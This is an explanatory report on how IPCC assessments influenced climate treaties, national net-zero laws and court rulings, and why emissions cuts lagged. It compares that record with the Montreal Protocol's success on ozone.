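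The IPCC's fifth assessment contributed a new idea, the carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide people can emit while keeping warming below a given level. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that peak warming depends mainly on the total ever emitted. The IPCC estimated that a better-than-two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C allowed about 2,900 billion tonnes in all. People had emitted about 1,900 billion by 2011, which left about 1,000 billion, or roughly 25 years of emissions at the rate of the time.

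A carbon budget raises the question of how much each country may emit, and negotiators left it out of the Paris Agreement. They did accept its implication that warming from carbon dioxide stops only when people remove as much of the gas as they emit. The parties agreed to aim for a balance between emissions and removals of all greenhouse gases in the second half of this century. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) calls the IPCC's assessments the scientific foundation of the agreement. That is a fair description of its long-term aims, but countries probably reached the agreement more because the method changed, so that each set its own target and nobody had to divide emissions among them, and because the United States and China made a joint climate announcement in November 2014.

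### The 1.5°C goal

The Paris goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C came from countries that expected to suffer most from 2°C. Small island states feared that 2°C of warming would put much of their land under water, and at Copenhagen they campaigned for 1.5°C with support from many of the poorest countries. They lost, but a year later in Cancún they got governments to agree to review the 2°C goal and consider strengthening it, possibly to 1.5°C.

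The review ran from 2013 to 2015 and brought together negotiators, IPCC authors and other experts. Their report, which drew heavily on the IPCC's fifth assessment, rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe. It gave small island states an official document to quote in Paris, where they joined a coalition that included the European Union and, late in the talks, the United States. The final agreement includes both the 2°C and 1.5°C limits.

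Researchers had done little work on 1.5°C until then, and the governments that had just adopted the goal asked the IPCC for a special report on it. Haas's theory mostly describes experts influencing governments, but here governments also influenced what experts studied. The process began when small islands, which have almost no power of the usual kind, demanded the target that became a treaty goal.

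The IPCC's special report, published in October 2018, found that warming of 2°C would do much more damage than 1.5°C. The world would lose 70 to 90 per cent of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99 per cent at 2°C. To hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions.

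In December 2018, two months after the IPCC published the report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had requested, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the COP in Katowice "welcome" it. But the report's date for reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions, around 2050, influenced national targets. Within days of the report's publication, the British government asked its statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to tighten the country's target of an 80 per cent cut by 2050. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. The European Union adopted the same date that December, and in 2020 China announced that it would reach carbon neutrality before 2060.

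Evidence of influence is rarely clearer than in the British case, where the request, the advice and the law all followed the report within nine months and the advisers used its findings. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Sweden legislated for net zero by 2045 in 2017, before the report existed. Solar and wind power had become much cheaper, and school strikes and street protests put pressure on governments from late 2018, although the protesters were quoting the IPCC. A promise for 2050 is also easy to make for politicians who will have left office by then. The report's finding on 2030, which would have required immediate action, had much less effect.

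In Glasgow in 2021, the parties to the Paris Agreement strengthened its temperature goal. They recognised that the effects of warming would be "much lower" at 1.5°C than at 2°C and resolved to pursue the lower limit. The International Court of Justice relied on that decision and a later one to conclude that 1.5°C is now the parties' primary temperature goal, and called it a "scientifically based consensus target". That description is true, but it leaves out that island governments chose the number because they wanted to survive, and that most of the science on it came later.

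### Emissions accounts and court cases

Some of the IPCC's most lasting effects come from its technical work. The UNFCCC requires its parties to publish inventories of their emissions using comparable methods, which the IPCC writes. Its Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories oversees this work, according to an EBSCO reference article.

The basic way to estimate a country's emissions from coal power is to multiply the tonnes of coal its power stations burned in a year by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide released per tonne of that coal. Countries without their own measurements can use the IPCC's default factors, and countries with better data should use their own. The same approach works for cement, rice fields and cattle. Without common rules, a government could meet a target by changing how it counts emissions, and nobody could add up the national pledges and compare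 the total with a temperature goal.

Greenhouse gas inventories fit Haas's idea that experts' influence lasts when it becomes part of an institution's routine. Parties to the Paris Agreement still use the IPCC's factors for converting other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, and have updated them, so a tonne of methane now counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Few ministers would know this figure or fight over it, and Ikenberry's study suggests that expert agreement should have the most effect on matters like this.

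Courts have also relied on the IPCC. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued the Dutch government for setting too low a target for emissions cuts. The judges treated the IPCC's range of 25 to 40 per cent for industrialised countries, which seemed to have failed after Copenhagen, as the best evidence of what the Netherlands owed its citizens. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. According to the legal scholar Katalin Sulyok, domestic and human rights courts now routinely rely on IPCC reports in climate cases.

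The most prominent example is the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked it what international law requires of states on climate change and what follows if they don't comply. The resolution had 132 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. Before the hearings, the judges met IPCC scientists to improve their understanding of the subject, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

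The Court delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025. It relied "primarily" on IPCC reports for the facts, and noted that the participants, who included oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas, agreed these were the best available science. Velasco and colleagues argue that line-by-line approval gives all 195 governments a stake in the findings, and the participants' agreement supports their argument.

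Approval can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges also quoted passages that governments had never debated line by line. They took the conclusion that 1.5°C is "not considered 'safe' for most nations" from a chapter of the 2018 report. They also used figures from a chapter of the 2022 report on cutting emissions, which show that developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4 per cent. Delegates had cut such comparisons from the 2014 summary, but judges can still use them when they appear in a chapter.

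The Court used this science to interpret duties that countries already had, since its opinion rests largely on existing international law (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, *ICJ*, 2025). It held that countries' freedom to choose their own Paris targets is limited, because together the targets must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. Countries must also act with due diligence, which means making a serious effort with the means available to them. Scientific findings help determine what counts as serious, because a state that knows the risk must do more about it. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Caroline Foster) describes the "best available science" as a standard that the Court applied when it assessed the risk of significant harm.

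IGSD's *Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026) shows that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also relied mainly on the IPCC when they found, in their advisory opinions on climate change, that emissions need "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and these courts can't make a large emitter comply. But national judges can cite the opinions in cases where their own rulings bind a government.

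### How much of this did the science cause?

A sceptic could argue that climate treaties followed IPCC reports because governments scheduled the reports to come before negotiations. The IPCC finished its 1990 report for a conference, updated it in 1992 for the treaty talks and wrote the 2018 report at the request of a COP. Negotiations would have followed these reports even if the reports had no influence. The usual list of reports paired with treaties also leaves out the third assessment. In January 2001 the IPCC announced stronger evidence that humans were causing the warming, and two months later President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. His administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work. The academy broadly agreed with it in June, but Bush did not change his mind.

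The sceptic can add that all governments accept the same summaries but have very different policies, so the summaries can't explain the differences. Oil wealth, voters, energy prices and the state of domestic industry are more likely to explain them. The end of the Cold War and a wave of public concern about the environment around 1990 could also explain why governments both funded climate science and wanted a treaty.

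The theories have weaknesses. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) notes that most research on epistemic communities looks only at groups of scientists and relies on single case studies. Haas's contributors did better by tracking policymakers' beliefs over time and comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they weren't. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for the IPCC as a whole, because there is no world without an IPCC to compare with. They also need to measure a report's salience, credibility and legitimacy before they know whether it was influential. Otherwise, they can easily decide afterward that an influential report must have had these qualities.

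These objections are strong against the claim that the IPCC caused the treaties, since the Villach scientists and the governments that listened to them might well have got a climate convention without it. They are much weaker against narrower claims, where we can trace how a scientific finding led to a legal text. If the IPCC had estimated methane's effect at 30 instead of 21, countries' obligations under Kyoto would have been different. If it hadn't published the range of 25 to 40 per cent, the Dutch judges would have needed another basis for their order. Without the 2018 report, the British government would have had no obvious reason to ask for new advice that October.

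The evidence that agreed climate science influenced policy is therefore strongest for how governments count emissions, which long-term goals they name and how judges read the law. It is weak for how much each country agrees to cut in the next few years, where most of the cost lies. Ikenberry's study would lead us to expect this pattern, but so would the simpler explanation that governments follow scientific advice most readily when it costs them little.

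## Why did agreed climate science not bring enough action?

Science has had the least influence on near-term emissions cuts, which largely determine how warm the planet will get. In 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, people emitted 22.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. In 2024 they emitted 39.6 billion, or 75 per cent more, according to EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), which the European Commission bases on its own emissions database. Emissions of all greenhouse gases together rose 65 per cent, according to EU Reporter.

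### The record since 1990

Emissions are close to their highest level, though they are growing more slowly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that people emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) notes that this is slightly below the 2024 figure, but that the difference is too small to show a direction. The newest data from the EDGAR emissions database instead show a rise of 0.9 per cent to a record (Gratton, 2026, *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025*).

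Scientists expect carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to more solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran. The closure of the strait of Hormuz caused an energy shock, and oil emissions are on course to fall by 1.9 per cent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) adds that a small rise is still possible, and that fires and forest damage in South-East Asia will probably push total carbon dioxide emissions to a record anyway.

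UNEP's forecast of warming by 2100 has fallen since the Paris Agreement. Warming could reach 2.8°C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). It would be 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. In 2015 the Climate Action Tracker, a research project, expected about 3.6°C under the policies of the time, and UNEP expected 3 to 3.5°C even if countries kept their new pledges. These forecasters used different methods, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

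| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source of latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide per year | 22.7bn tonnes (1990) | 39.6bn tonnes (2024) | EDGAR |
| Growth in all greenhouse gases | 1.7% a year (1990–2015) | 0.8% a year (since 2016) | UNEP, in Carbon Brief |
| Growth in total carbon dioxide | 1.7% a year (2006–2015) | 0.3% a year (2016–2025) | Global Carbon Budget |
| Warming by 2100, policies in place | About 3.6°C (2015) | 2.8°C (2026) | UNEP, in Mail & Guardian |
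| Warming by 2100, pledges kept | 3–3.5°C (2015) | 2.6°C (2026) | UNEP, in Mail & Guardian |

The improvement is not secure. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put warming at 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, and the outlook worsened within a year. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote UNEP's 2026 report, blamed the American exit from the Paris Agreement and higher estimates of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies will achieve narrowed, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the exit.

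UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid going well past 1.5°C. In its most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls. That would require countries to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Their latest pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

### Costs at home and benefits elsewhere

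UNEP calculates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Britain produces about 0.7 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so stopping all its emissions for five years would prevent less than a thousandth of a degree of warming. British people would pay for this immediately, while most of the benefit would go to people in other countries, many of whom haven't been born yet. Britain would also get some benefits at home, such as cleaner air and lower spending on imported fuel.

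Politicians have good reason to fear the people who would pay for climate policies. In December 2018 the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests"). Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after the party that had promised to scrap it won an election.

Domestic politics could also explain these cases, without free riding. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that climate policy depends mostly on fights within each country between groups that would lose from it, such as coal companies, and groups that would gain. They found little evidence that governments hold back because other governments do. For example, the EU and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol a year after the United States had rejected it.

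Other countries' efforts at least matter in political arguments. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that set targets for rich countries without committing developing countries to limit their emissions. Some senators may have used China and India as an excuse, but the argument would not have worked if voters had thought it irrelevant. Either way, coal miners and motorists already know what they would lose from climate policy, and more accurate estimates of global warming don't reduce those losses.

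Countries also differ in what they would gain and lose from action. In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted governments' positions from how badly a problem would hurt their country and how much it would cost to reduce the pollution.

| | Cutting pollution is cheap | Cutting pollution is expensive |
|---|---|---|
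| **The problem would hurt the country badly** | Pusher: wants strict rules | Intermediate: torn between the two |
| **The problem would hurt the country little** | Bystander: has no strong view | Dragger: resists strict rules |

A country's position in environmental talks may depend on how much harm it faces and how much it would cost to cut emissions. When tested on European talks about acid rain and on the talks to protect the ozone layer, this idea accounted for many of the positions countries took, and it works fairly well for climate too. Small island states could lose much of their land and have few emissions to cut, so they push for action. India is highly exposed to heat and floods but still relies on coal, so its position falls in between. Russia sells oil and gas and has often slowed action down.

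Saudi Arabia is harder to explain, because extreme heat threatens it more than most countries. It still resists climate action, which suggests that its government cares more about losing oil income than about future damage from heat. This limits what scientists can achieve by showing a country how vulnerable it is, since the government may learn more about the damage and still put oil income first.

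### Who owes what

The biggest disputes between rich and poor countries are about responsibility. According to EDGAR, China and India accounted for more than three-quarters of the growth in fossil carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2024, and each now emits over five times as much as in 1990. Over the same period, American emissions fell by 7 per cent and the EU's by 35 per cent.

An American politician can conclude that no agreement will work unless China cuts its emissions. An Indian politician can reply that India has more than a sixth of the world's people but emits 8 per cent of its fossil carbon dioxide, and that rich countries emitted most of the total since 1850 while they were becoming rich. These numbers are sound. Scientists can measure past and present emissions, but whether a country should pay for what its factories emitted in 1900 is a question of fairness.

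Countries argue about money in much the same way. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100bn a year by 2020 for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. They met the target in 2022, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count. At the 2024 UN climate summit in Baku, rich countries promised to lead in raising $300bn a year by 2035, although developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

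At the 2025 COP, governments called for tripling the money for adaptation by 2035, but at COP31 in Antalya they couldn't agree on the amount to triple, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports. The Ghanaian minister Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, speaking for the African negotiators, said that "a commitment without a baseline cannot be called finance".

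The EU's carbon border charge has added another grievance. Importers of goods such as steel and cement now pay for the emissions that went into making them, so that European factories don't lose business to competitors who pay nothing for carbon. Economists often recommend such charges to discourage free riding, but many developing countries see this one as a rich bloc taxing their exports to solve a problem it helped cause.

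### Companies that spread doubt

Some companies tried to persuade the public that scientists had not reached agreement. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method to the tobacco industry in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Cigarette makers couldn't show that smoking was safe, so they paid for research and publicity suggesting that experts still disagreed. Oreskes and Conway found that a small group of conservative American physicists, who had made their names in Cold War weapons research, later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke and global warming.

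Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had directed a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. In 1996 he led the attack on Benjamin Santer over the IPCC's finding of a "discernible human influence" on global climate.

The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, had good climate forecasts of its own. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared all the known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63 to 83 per cent of the projections accurate. On average the company's scientists expected warming of about 0.2°C per decade, which is close to what happened, and their forecasts were as good as those of university and government researchers.

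ExxonMobil's public messages were very different. Supran and Oreskes found in 2017 that 80 per cent of its internal documents acknowledged that humans were warming the planet, but only 12 per cent of its paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did. The company rejects the accusation that it knew about climate change and misled the public.

The evidence that companies spread doubt is strong, but it is harder to say how much difference this made. In 2002 the American pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty, because he thought voters would change their views if they came to believe the question was settled. Campaigns like these probably delayed action in the United States, but they explain much less about China or India, whose governments approved the IPCC's summaries and went on building coal plants, or about European countries that accept the science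 and still cut emissions too slowly. ExxonMobil is a small example of the same problem, since it had accurate forecasts and a strong financial reason not to act on them.

### The American exit

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC, the IPCC and commodity groups such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). His stated reason was that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". He did not dispute any scientific finding in the order, though he has called climate change a hoax elsewhere.

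A country leaves the UNFCCC one year after giving formal notice. The Senate approved the treaty in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president can withdraw from it without the Senate's consent. A government can leave the IPCC by no longer taking part. The United States had effectively done so already by missing two of the panel's meetings in 2025, after attending every earlier one since 1988.

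Several experts told Carbon Brief that the order would therefore change little in practice. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, called it "symbolically and politically huge" but thought the treaties would survive. American scientists are still working on the next assessment. Other channels were used to nominate 55 authors from American institutions, and philanthropists are helping to pay for their travel.

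Sue Biniaz, who helped negotiate the Paris Agreement for the American government, warned that climate talks could become harder without the United States, which had often brokered deals. The United States can also put pressure on the talks from outside. In 2025 it threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan.

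The American government also asked UNEP to remove the data about the United States from the 2025 Emissions Gap Report after the deadline for comments had passed, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, refused, saying it was "one planet". UNEP estimated that the American withdrawal and policy changes would add about 0.1°C to global warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

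Better science would probably not have prevented the exit. Evidence that humans are warming the planet has grown stronger since 1990, while the United States has joined the convention, rejected Kyoto, joined the Paris Agreement, left it, rejoined it and left it again. Neither the science nor the scheme of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta can explain these reversals, because the evidence has kept moving in one direction, and the country's exposure to climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions don't change much from one election to the next. The reversals followed changes of president, and climate policy has become a matter of party loyalty in American politics.

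### The collapse in Antalya

Negotiators at COP31 worked almost 50 hours past their deadline, but the Antalya pact still failed. The pact was meant to be the cover decision, the general statement that sums up what a conference has decided. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), no COP had ended without a cover decision since Copenhagen in 2009.

Governments went to Antalya with recent evidence. UNEP had published a report on going past 1.5°C in September, as WRI's *Statement* (2026) records, and its new Emissions Gap Report in October. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, reports that the failed draft acknowledged that temperatures would exceed 1.5°C in the coming years and that the remaining carbon budget was shrinking fast.

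At COP28 in 2023, governments had agreed for the first time to "transition away from fossil fuels", but the EU and others found those words missing from the draft in Antalya. The draft set a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy people use by 2035, without requiring that electricity to be clean. It also called for capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, which critics saw as a way to keep burning fossil fuels.

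Two accounts of the final days differ on who was to blame. According to the European Parliament's researchers, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 countries refused to adopt a text that left them out. Writing for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) say in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the EU caused the collapse by threatening to walk out unless the text referred to the transition. They say that many developing countries would have adopted the text despite its weaknesses on finance. They also dispute the figure of 130, because groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand.

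The treaty has 198 parties, so the counts of 130 countries on one side and more than 100 on the other can't both be right if they refer to the same question. They may refer to different questions, since a country could want the final text to mention fossil fuels and still oppose the detailed phase-out plan that the EU wanted to include. Both accounts also come from sources with a stake in the matter. The European Parliament is an EU institution, and Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed negotiators and lean towards the groups that opposed the EU.

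The objectors included Panama and the Marshall Islands as well as the EU, according to the Mail & Guardian. But the African negotiators' complaints about finance make it plausible that many poor countries had other priorities. Under the consensus rule, the oil exporters could keep fossil fuels out of the text, and the EU and its allies could reject what was left.

Better science could hardly have changed this result, since the draft already accepted what scientists had found about warming. It might help on the narrower question of how much carbon people can realistically capture. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and doubts that this is achievable. Current removal, excluding tree planting and similar methods, offsets less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to Global Carbon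 Budget. Better evidence on costs and limits would make it harder for an oil exporter to promise that capture will deal with the emissions from continued production, but the exporter would still have oil to sell.

### Where the progress came from

According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and that emissions from power stations fell by 0.9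 per cent.

*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering the warming forecasts. Falling prices probably mattered at least as much. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. In 2024 Pakistani households and companies bought huge numbers of cheap Chinese panels, mainly because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable, so their purchases did not depend on accepting the IPCC's findings.

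Some falls in emissions had nothing to do with climate policy. Russia's fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by almost a third in the 1990s because the Soviet economy had collapsed. Britain has halved its emissions since 1990, but the early cuts came largely from newly privatised power companies switching from coal to cheaper gas. Climate laws contributed more later. A carbon tax made coal unprofitable, subsidies paid for offshore wind farms, and the last British coal power station closed in 2024.

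Legislatures can also undo national laws. In 2022 the US Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy, and three years later a new majority cut many of them back. The spread of cheap technology is harder to reverse, because companies keep buying it after a government stops supporting it.

Solar power became cheap partly because governments paid for it when it was expensive. Engineers developed early panels for satellites, and the oil crises of the 1970s brought in money for research. In 2000, partly to protect the climate, Germany guaranteed solar producers a price far above the market rate for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and panel prices fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. Scientists' warnings had given politicians in a few rich countries a reason to subsidise a technology that many other countries later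 bought because it was cheap. This may be how climate science has done most to reduce emissions.

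## Why was the ozone layer protected faster than the climate?

The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, were destroying it. In 1987, governments agreed on a treaty to cut CFCs. They have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Scientists gave early warnings and wrote regular assessments on both ozone and climate, so the much better results on ozone probably have more to do with incentives than with expert advice.

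### From a theory to a treaty

In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs endangered the ozone layer because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and is then free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

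Some companies and governments acted on the theory quickly. *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a teaching page, describes how the aerosol maker Johnson Wax gave up CFCs and Oregon banned them in spray cans. The US federal government followed in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Du Pont, the largest producer, disputed the theory. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the bans.

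The scientific case didn't grow steadily stronger in these years. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Countries that had already banned CFC aerosols wanted everyone else to do the same, which would have required little further change from them. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its companies could easily meet because they had capacity to spare.

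Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in the winds or solar activity. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, delegates to the treaty talks deliberately disregarded the hole because nobody could yet explain it.

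On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. NASA's research aircraft were then flying into the ozone hole from southern Chile. Two weeks after the signing, the researchers announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were most concentrated. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks Du Pont promised to stop making CFCs.

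### How the protocol changes what countries gain

Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were also the best placed to make substitutes. Du Pont stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980 because it saw no market for a more expensive product. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed buyers. Once American rules looked likely, Du Pont also had a reason to want a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors.

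Under the protocol, members may not trade CFCs with non-members or import certain products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. This stops factories from moving to a country without controls and exporting from there. It also makes staying out more expensive as membership grows. Suppose complying costs a country 5 units, and it loses 0.1 units for each member it can't trade freely with. With 20 members, the country loses 2 units by staying out and saves 5, so it stays out. With 100 members, it would lose 10, so it joins.

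Countries also needed some assurance that others would act too. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join until rich countries agreed to pay. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea also joined. It exported large quantities of electronics and cars, so it had reason to fear the trade limits.

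At least every four years, three expert panels report to the parties on the state of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can judge when a particular kind of refrigerator or solvent could do without a chemical. Governments don't approve the science panel's summary line by line, as they do with the IPCC's. The authors and other scientists settled the latest summary at a review meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to a timetable published by NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency.

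The parties can then tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can decide, and the decision binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The UN climate conference (COP) can't tighten national climate targets by a binding majority vote.

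| Year | New evidence | What the parties decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Assessment of 1985; cause of the hole unsettled | Industrialised countries halve CFCs by the end of the century |
| 1990 | Chlorine confirmed as the cause; first panel reports | End CFCs by 2000; set up the Multilateral Fund |
| 1992 | Second panel reports, with larger ozone losses | End CFCs by 1996 |
| 2016 | HFCs, common substitutes for CFCs, found to be strong greenhouse gases | Kigali Amendment: cut HFCs by about 80 per cent or more by 2047 |

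The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to gases that warm the planet but don't harm ozone. It could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Governments accepted binding cuts in these gases within a year of the Paris Agreement, which let each country choose its own target.

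### Recovery, and what the protocol still misses

The 2022 assessment estimated that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

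The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of unusually strong polar winds. NOAA (2026) reported that it could have been at least a million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their 2000 peak.

The protocol also has a gap, because it exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found far higher emissions. The leaks could delay full recovery of the ozone layer by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026).

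Funding is also shrinking. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the technology panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and nearly half of it was left over from earlier years. Governments have an unusually good record of following the ozone panels' advice, but this time they agreed to little more than half of the lowest estimate. They also couldn't agree on new air-monitoring stations, even though instruments were detecting more of the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23 than countries had reported.

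### What the United States expected to gain

The economist Scott Barrett has argued, most fully in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that the ozone treaty worked because of incentives. He relied on estimates for the United States that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made while preparing its CFC rules. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compared the same figures with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The two sets of figures are in dollars of different years.

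| American costs and benefits | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575bn | $21bn | +$3,554bn |
| Same CFC cuts, by the United States alone | $1,373bn | $21bn | +$1,352bn |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12bn | $325bn | −$313bn |

Most of the benefit the EPA estimated from protecting the ozone layer was the value it placed on preventing over 5 million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Many of these people had not been born, and another agency might have given them less weight. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so acting would have been worthwhile even if the EPA had greatly overstated the benefits.

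Cutting CFCs would have benefited the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country had cut them. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to it.

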